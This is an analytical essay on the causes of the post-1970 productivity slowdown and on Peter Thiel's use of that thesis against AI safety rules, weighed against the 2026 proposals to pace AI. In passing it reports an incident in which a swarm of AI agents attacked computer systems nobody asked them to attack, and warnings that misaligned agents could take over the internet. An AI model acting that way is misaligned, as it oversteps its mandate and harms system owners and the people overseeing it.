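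Gordon's best evidence is the long productivity record, which shows faster growth from 1920 to 1970 than in the decades before or after. This makes the postwar boom the exception and the slow growth since then closer to normal. His account explains the timing less well. The main inventions were in place by 1940, and he attributes the next thirty years of fast growth to wartime advances in manufacturing and to later offshoots such as motorways, air conditioning and jet airliners. That is plausible, but a similar explanation could fit a slowdown in 1955 or 1990. The list of great inventions is also clear only in hindsight, so it gives little reason to think that another such cluster can't come.

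Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a related case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He thinks Americans lived off "low-hanging fruit": free land, easy technological gains and a large supply of clever children with little schooling. About 6% of young Americans finished high school in 1900, compared with roughly three-quarters by the late 1960s, and a country can make that leap only once. Free land does little to explain a break in the 1970s, since settlers had taken most of the good land by 1900. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* notes that Cowen describes a phase that will eventually end, whereas Gordon has spoken of the "death of innovation".

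### Oil, services and skills

The oil shocks fit the timing of the slowdown better than any other explanation. The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, just as productivity growth slowed. Expensive oil made many energy-hungry machines and factories unprofitable to run. Their owners used them less or scrapped them early, but statisticians still counted them as capital, so measured productivity fell. In *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* (2004), William Nordhaus compared industries and found the slowdown concentrated in those that used or supplied the most energy, such as pipelines, electric utilities and oil extraction.

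Oil prices can explain much of the slowdown in the 1970s but rather little of it in the next four decades. The price of crude fell by about half in 1986, yet productivity growth did not recover until 1995. It slowed again after 2004, when oil prices were only beginning another rise.

Thiel includes the oil shocks in his own account. He told the Salient that the country could have either moved towards industries that use less energy or found a cheap substitute for oil, and that it gave up the substitute when it gave up nuclear power. But reactors make electricity, and oil supplied only about a sixth of American electricity in 1973. Most oil went into cars, lorries, aircraft and heating, which reactors could not have powered without huge changes to vehicles and buildings.

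Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, gives a more cheerful explanation in *Fully Grown* (2020). As people get richer and goods get cheaper, they spend more of their income on services such as teaching, nursing and restaurant meals. Productivity rises slowly in these services because customers are mostly buying the worker's time. Thiel made much the same point to the Salient, saying that a waiter or kindergarten teacher isn't very different from one a hundred years ago. Families also had fewer children, so the population aged, and gains in schooling levelled off once most people finished high school.

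Growth in output per person fell from about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1% after 2000. Vollrath attributes roughly 0.8 percentage points of that fall to slower growth in the size and skills of the workforce relative to the population, and another 0.2 to the shift to services. His calculation covers the slowdown after 2000, not the one in the 1970s. Slower growth in skills also can't explain the earlier drop in total factor productivity, because that measure already excludes schooling's contribution.

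### Bureaucracy without regulators

David Graeber, an anarchist anthropologist who debated Thiel in New York in 2014, shared his disappointment but gave almost the opposite explanation. In *Of Flying Cars and the Declining Rate of Profit* (2012), Graeber argued that corporate management had spread from business into universities and government. Scientists now compete for grants by promising results in advance, which rewards safe projects and takes time away from research. He also thought that governments and investors had moved money from technologies that might transform society to ones that help discipline workers and watch citizens.

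Some evidence supports the complaint about paperwork. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American universities and funding agencies, surveyed scientists with federal grants in 2012 and found that administration took up about 42% of their research time. Thiel similarly says that in the 1950s and 1960s the Pentagon's research agency was one person who knew twenty great people and gave them money, until formal applications and peer review replaced him in the 1970s.

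Nobody ran a comparable survey in 1960, so it is hard to say how much worse the burden has become. Big organisations also produced some of the achievements that both men admired. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its height, including many managers. Graeber's claim about control is even harder to test, because the military paid for much of the research in the 1950s and 1960s too. Graeber predicted that less bureaucratic parts of the world would slowly take over from the United States and its allies. China now dominates the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, but few people would say it has little bureaucracy.

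Some of the evidence that bureaucracy has slowed science could equally show that science has become harder. Thiel complained to the Salient that only about 2% of grants from the National Institutes of Health go to scientists under 40, whereas Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity. Cautious committees may well prefer older applicants. But Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), found that American inventors were also getting older at their first patent, becoming more specialised and working in larger teams, as one would expect if each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Thiel himself argued in 2011 from the premise that it takes half a lifetime to master a field.

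### Were people less afraid before 1970?

Thiel's broadest explanation is that people came to fear technology itself, above all because of nuclear weapons. Growth was fast from 1945 to 1970, so he has to explain why the fear took 25 years to slow it. He told the Salient that culture changes first in childhood, and that the baby boomers grew up on Dr. Seuss instead of violent adventures such as Tintin and the Hardy Boys, and lost interest in going to the moon.

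The dates rule this out as a cause of the original slowdown. *The Cat in the Hat* came out in 1957, and the oldest baby boomers were 27 in 1973. People born decades earlier ran the utilities, laboratories and congressional committees at the time.

Isegoria's blog post *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (2014) reproduces much of a reply by the writer Virginia Postrel, who denies that mid-century Americans were confident about technology. In February 1961 Time magazine warned that automation was destroying jobs. At least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* featured dangerous or runaway computers. A majority of Americans thought the Apollo programme worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the landing. In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker complained that the economy had "apparently gone sterile" since 1913, though he was writing near the end of the fastest half-century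 of productivity growth in American history. His mistake is a good reason to distrust general impressions of stagnation, including Thiel's.

Postrel agrees that attitudes changed, but she traces the fear to experience. Americans had believed in progress because they remembered epidemics and ironing in the summer heat, and could see that life had improved. They lost that belief as motorways destroyed neighbourhoods and insecticides damaged eagles' eggs. If she is right, some of what Thiel calls risk aversion was a reasonable response to damage that people had seen. Her examples don't rule out that fear had an effect after 1970, because anxious people had far more legal means of stopping a project in 1971 than in 1961.

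### How much growth has regulation cost?

Dawson and Seater (2013) made the largest estimate in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, where they concluded that added regulation had cut growth by about two percentage points a year. They counted the pages of the Code of Federal Regulations, which compiles the federal rules in force, for every year from 1949 to 2005 and tested statistically how output and productivity moved with the count. In an earlier version, *The Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Regulation* (Seater and Dawson, 2008), they wrote that changes in regulation and tax rates offered "a straightforward explanation" of the 1970s slowdown.

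An effect of two points a year is too large to believe. It implies that the United States would have produced about $54 trillion in 2011, or more than $170,000 per person, instead of $15 trillion. No sizeable country came close to that, however light its rules. The method helps explain the result, because it counts a page that bans a product the same as a page that defines a form. And with only one country and one rising series of page counts, it is easy to mistake the effects of other changes over the same decades, such as the growth of services, for the effects of regulation.

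Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto used more detailed data. They counted words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules that apply to each of 22 industries, and compared how the industries fared. They estimated that regulation had slowed growth by 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980, and that the economy would otherwise have been about 25% larger by 2012. Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* criticised the White House in 2017 for relying on this one figure, which was then in an unpublished working paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. An economics journal has since published the paper. The estimate still depends on the paper's model of how companies invest, and it covers only rules added after 1980, when the slowdown was already several years old.

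*The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, also from Mercatus, compares American states and concludes that 10% more restrictions reduce a typical state's yearly growth by about a seventh, for example from 2% to about 1.7%. Slow growth can itself lead politicians to add or remove rules, so the researchers used only the differences in regulation that a state's age predicts, on the theory that interest groups pile up restrictions over time. This method works only if a state's age affects growth solely through regulation. But the oldest states are mostly in the east, and Americans have been moving south and west since the Second World War partly for sunshine and cheaper housing.

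All these studies find a cost, and some cost is likely. But their estimates of its size vary so widely that none of them can settle how much of the slowdown regulation caused.

### Telling the explanations apart

The start of the slowdown fits regulation as a cause, because the federal rulebook grew fastest between the early 1960s and the late 1970s. In 1970 President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency, and Congress passed the law that created a workplace safety agency. But the rulebook's growth slowed in the 1980s, and productivity growth didn't recover for more than a decade. If each new rule raised costs only once, productivity growth should have recovered when the flow of new rules slowed. Regulation can explain the long slump only if old rules keep suppressing new inventions. That may be true of nuclear reactors, but it is much harder to show for the whole economy.

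Productivity growth fell across the rich world after 1973, in countries with very different regulators. France kept building reactors and drew about three-quarters of its electricity from them by 1990. Its output per hour had grown by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, but grew by less than 3% a year over the next two decades. Part of that decline was inevitable, because France had been catching up with American technology and was running out of things to copy. Still, its growth slowed even though it avoided stagnation in nuclear power, Thiel's main example. Research productivity has fallen abroad too. Böing and Hünermund repeated the Bloom calculations for Germany and China and found similar declines, as Nintil, a blog on science and economics, notes. Shared causes such as oil prices and the growing difficulty of making discoveries fit this pattern better than American rules do, although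 many rich countries tightened their environmental laws at about the same time.

Comparing industries within one country avoids many of these problems. In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that the long fall in new business formation was no worse in heavily regulated industries than in others. Tabarrok is a well-known critic of the FDA, so he had no obvious wish to clear regulators of blame. However, their paper measured start-ups rather than productivity.

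Wayne Gray's *The Cost of Regulation* (1987) comes closest to answering the question Thiel raises. It compared 450 manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1978 and found that productivity slowed more in those that faced more enforcement of pollution and workplace safety rules. Gray attributed about 30% of the manufacturing slowdown of the 1970s to these rules. Oil prices may explain some of that 30%, because steel mills, paper mills and chemical plants polluted heavily and also used a lot of energy. Even if regulation caused all of it, about 70% of the manufacturing slowdown must have had other causes.

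## How is the thesis used against AI safety rules, and does the comparison hold?

Thiel now uses the slowdown since 1970 as a warning about AI. He thinks that fear stopped one great technology, nuclear power, and could stop another. He has spread the argument over interviews, lectures and essays, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Without economic growth a society turns zero-sum, so people can get ahead only by taking from one another.
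2. AI is the main technology still advancing quickly, so growth depends on it.
3. Fear of catastrophe leads people to demand control over dangerous technology. The control has to be worldwide, because research banned in one country can move to another.
4. Worldwide control would end both technological progress and political freedom.

Thiel concludes that a world government formed to prevent disaster would be the most insidious danger, according to the Christian magazine Seen & Unseen.

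The fourth premise needs explaining, since a world that controlled AI could presumably still hold elections. In the Catholic Herald's (2026) explanation, new technologies keep creating new centres of power, so no single power can dominate for long. If people become too afraid to invent, new centres of power stop forming, and whoever is strongest can stay dominant.

The third premise is the weakest. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. Governments later settled for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, with inspectors to monitor compliance. Eighty years of fear of nuclear weapons have not produced a world government. Thiel is responding to a real demand for international control, though. Some AI safety researchers want a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the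 size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research until companies can build superintelligence safely. Their agreement would leave today's AI in use and restrict only one line of research.

Thiel could leave worldwide control out of his argument and make the more modest claim that American rules alone could stall AI, as he thinks they stalled nuclear reactors. Most of his allies make this claim.

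### The Antichrist and "peace and safety"

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a tyrant who deceives the world before Christ returns. Thiel expects such a figure to win power by talking constantly about Armageddon, including disasters caused by AI, and by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He told the Hoover Institution that the Antichrist is also a type of person, and that Nero and perhaps Napoleon were examples.

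Thiel tied this to stagnation in his 2025 interview with Ross Douthat. The Washington Stand, a Christian news outlet, quotes him as saying "the entire world has submitted for 50 years to peace and safetyism".

That September Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco. The Washington Post reported on leaked recordings, in which he said that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been a mad scientist, but today's would want to stop science. He called the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the "legionnaires" remark to a later essay, which doesn't mention them.

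That essay is one of two that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious magazine. In *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), they read four works of fiction as stories about science and the Antichrist. In one of them, the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien attack to frighten the superpowers into forming a world government. Thiel and Wolfe reject the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon and hope for a third way, but they don't describe it or discuss any AI rule. *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) is about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI once, among the dangers that young people fear.

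Thiel was more direct at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, where he called the pope an unwitting "Chinese communist agent" for asking governments to regulate AI, according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026). The National Catholic Reporter notes that Thiel's critics find his worldview closer to Cold War geopolitics than to theology.

In the autumn Thiel gave four more lectures in Nashville, totaling about six hours. Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complained that Thiel never delivered what he had promised. Thiel's remarks there about AI come from recordings that Politico obtained. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, quotes his claim that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety research, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

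Thiel once funded AI safety research himself. From 2006 he gave more than $1 million to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2015 he was among the first backers of OpenAI, then a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely. His objection is therefore not that the dangers are imaginary. But his religious argument gives no way to distinguish a step towards tyranny from an ordinary precaution such as a seat-belt law, which also promises safety.

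### Andreessen, Vance, Sacks and Bostrom

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the comparison with nuclear power in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces a new technology, was invented to block nuclear power, and he called the result perhaps the worst mistake of Western society in his lifetime. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". AI systems were much weaker then than they are now. Even Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and now wants to slow down, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such limited models.

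Vice President Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel funded, warned an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

David Sacks, who worked with Thiel at PayPal and co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has made that suspicion his main argument. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies could afford to comply and start-ups couldn't. This worry about fixed costs is reasonable. A $20 million audit bill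 hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue, but it would bankrupt a start-up that has raised $10 million. A law could exempt small developers, though safety advocates point out that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

Sacks predicts regulatory capture, which would let AI keep advancing but leave fewer companies in control of it, whereas Thiel fears that AI would stop advancing.

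Nick Bostrom is the most surprising member of this group, because he did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he argued that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation, and that only much stronger policing and global governance might prevent this. That is close to Thiel's third premise, and Bostrom takes the remedy seriously. But he had also listed permanent stagnation, alongside extinction, as a kind of existential catastrophe. In 2023 he told UnHerd that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, and that fear might overshoot and block it, though he didn't think this was likely.

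### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They called this "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines the term as moderating how soon developers build AIs above a set level of capability.

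Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

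At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside each company. To limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI, it would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The government could block training or releases. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

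Regulation has not stalled AI so far. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. California and the European Union had already imposed some duties on large developers, but American commitments remain largely voluntary. The clearest delay was Anthropic's own decision to put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Meanwhile progress has sped up. Amodei noted in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the major AI companies.

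Fast progress doesn't rule out a stall later, however. Orders for American reactors collapsed in just two years.

### Who gains from the rules?

Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Palantir sells data analysis to governments, so it benefits from light rules on surveillance. Founders Fund has invested in AI companies that would have to pay for audits and accept delays.

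Amodei's critics make the same charge against him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Sceptics quoted in Scientific American saw Anthropic's earlier call for a pause as business strategy. Founders Fund helped lead an investment round in Anthropic in February 2026, so Thiel has money on both sides of the dispute.

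Whether Thiel's warning is right depends on how nuclear power stalled and whether AI could stall in the same way. His financial interest doesn't settle either question. Amodei has a financial interest too, so rejecting arguments on that basis would mean rejecting both of theirs.

### Cost and delay

A wait of 60 to 90 days is far shorter than the decade-plus that American reactors took to build by the late 1970s, but AI developers would have to repeat it with every new model. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and must wait 90 days before using each one to help build the next. If it could do nothing useful in the meantime, each cycle would take nine months instead of six, and ten generations would take seven and a half years instead of five.

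This is the worst case, because the rule would still let engineers use older models to work on the next one. Even then, the schedule grows by half, whereas reactor construction times had roughly tripled since the 1960s. The financial loss would also be smaller. Ninety days of interest at 10% on a $10 billion data centre comes to about $250 million, and the centre, unlike an unfinished reactor, can earn money during the delay by running existing models.

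Unpredictable rules also hurt utilities. A company can plan around a fixed 90-day wait, but the government's power to block training or releases would still leave it with this uncertainty. If officials used that power without clear standards, a developer could spend billions on a model and then be barred from releasing it. This part of Amodei's plan resembles nuclear licensing far more than the wait does.

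### Substitutes and foreign competition

Utilities could easily abandon nuclear power because they could build coal plants and sell the same electricity. A moderate rise in cost or risk was enough to make them switch. For demanding work, weaker models are a poor substitute for the most capable AI, so companies that want it are more likely to wait or pay extra. The lack of a good substitute makes a stall less likely, but it would also make a stall more harmful.

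Foreign rivals also matter more in AI than they did in nuclear power. France took no customers from American utilities when it kept building reactors, because nobody sends electricity across the Atlantic, so French competition did not limit how far American rules could slow reactor construction. A Chinese AI company can sell to the same customers as an American one, and its models may have military uses. Sacks therefore warns that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei agrees, and says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, unless China agrees to slow down too.

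Thiel can worry that safety rules will make the United States fall behind China, or that they will lead to worldwide control, but both can't happen at once. If China refuses to cooperate, American rules may put the United States behind, but the worldwide control he fears won't come about. If China does cooperate, worldwide control becomes more plausible, but the United States can slow down without falling behind.

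### Can a mistaken rule be undone?

No American industry for reprocessing nuclear fuel developed after the ban on it ended, and French builders lost much of their skill during the long gap between reactors. An AI company that waits 90 days keeps its engineers and chips, so a mistaken wait would be easy to reverse, but a ten-year ban would not be.

Thiel's side can reply that temporary rules tend to last longer than expected. In 1976, for example, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of spent fuel. That may have sounded like a short delay, but half a century later the country still has no permanent site for the fuel.

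The memo from Altman and Brockman carries a similar risk. Its proposal would require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence, but nobody yet knows what would count as proof, so the limit could last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should. Congress could put an expiry date in the law so that supporters would have to win the argument again, but it often renews such laws.

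### How bad could the harm be?

United Nations agencies forecast in 2005 that Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, could eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Societies could recover from that, as they have from reactor accidents, but not from human extinction, which many AI researchers also consider possible.

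A rough calculation can weigh Andreessen's claim about lives lost to delay against the risk of extinction. About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI would prevent all of those deaths, a safety rule that postponed it by a year would save more lives than the delay lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, since 62 million is roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The break-even point is much lower if future generations count, or if AI would prevent only some of the deaths.

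Nobody can measure whether a given rule cuts the risk by two percentage points or by none, which weakens this argument. The argument also assumes that the delay ends. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which likewise considers only people now alive, often favours moving quickly towards superintelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

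Nuclear power is therefore a poor guide to how much caution AI deserves. When a technology's worst accidents are regional, strict rules can easily do more harm than they prevent. The same strictness might be justified for AI if the harm it prevented would be permanent.

### Accidents can stall a technology too

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors, and most of them have never restarted. If stricter rules had prevented the accident, they would have helped Japanese nuclear power more than lighter ones. Thiel's account of nuclear history includes the drawbacks of precautions but leaves out this benefit.

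Self-driving cars are an example closer to AI. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about six metres along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding, so the accident ended Cruise's programme but did not stop the technology.

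A serious accident with a general-purpose AI model might be harder to blame on a single company. Amodei wrote that incidents like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.
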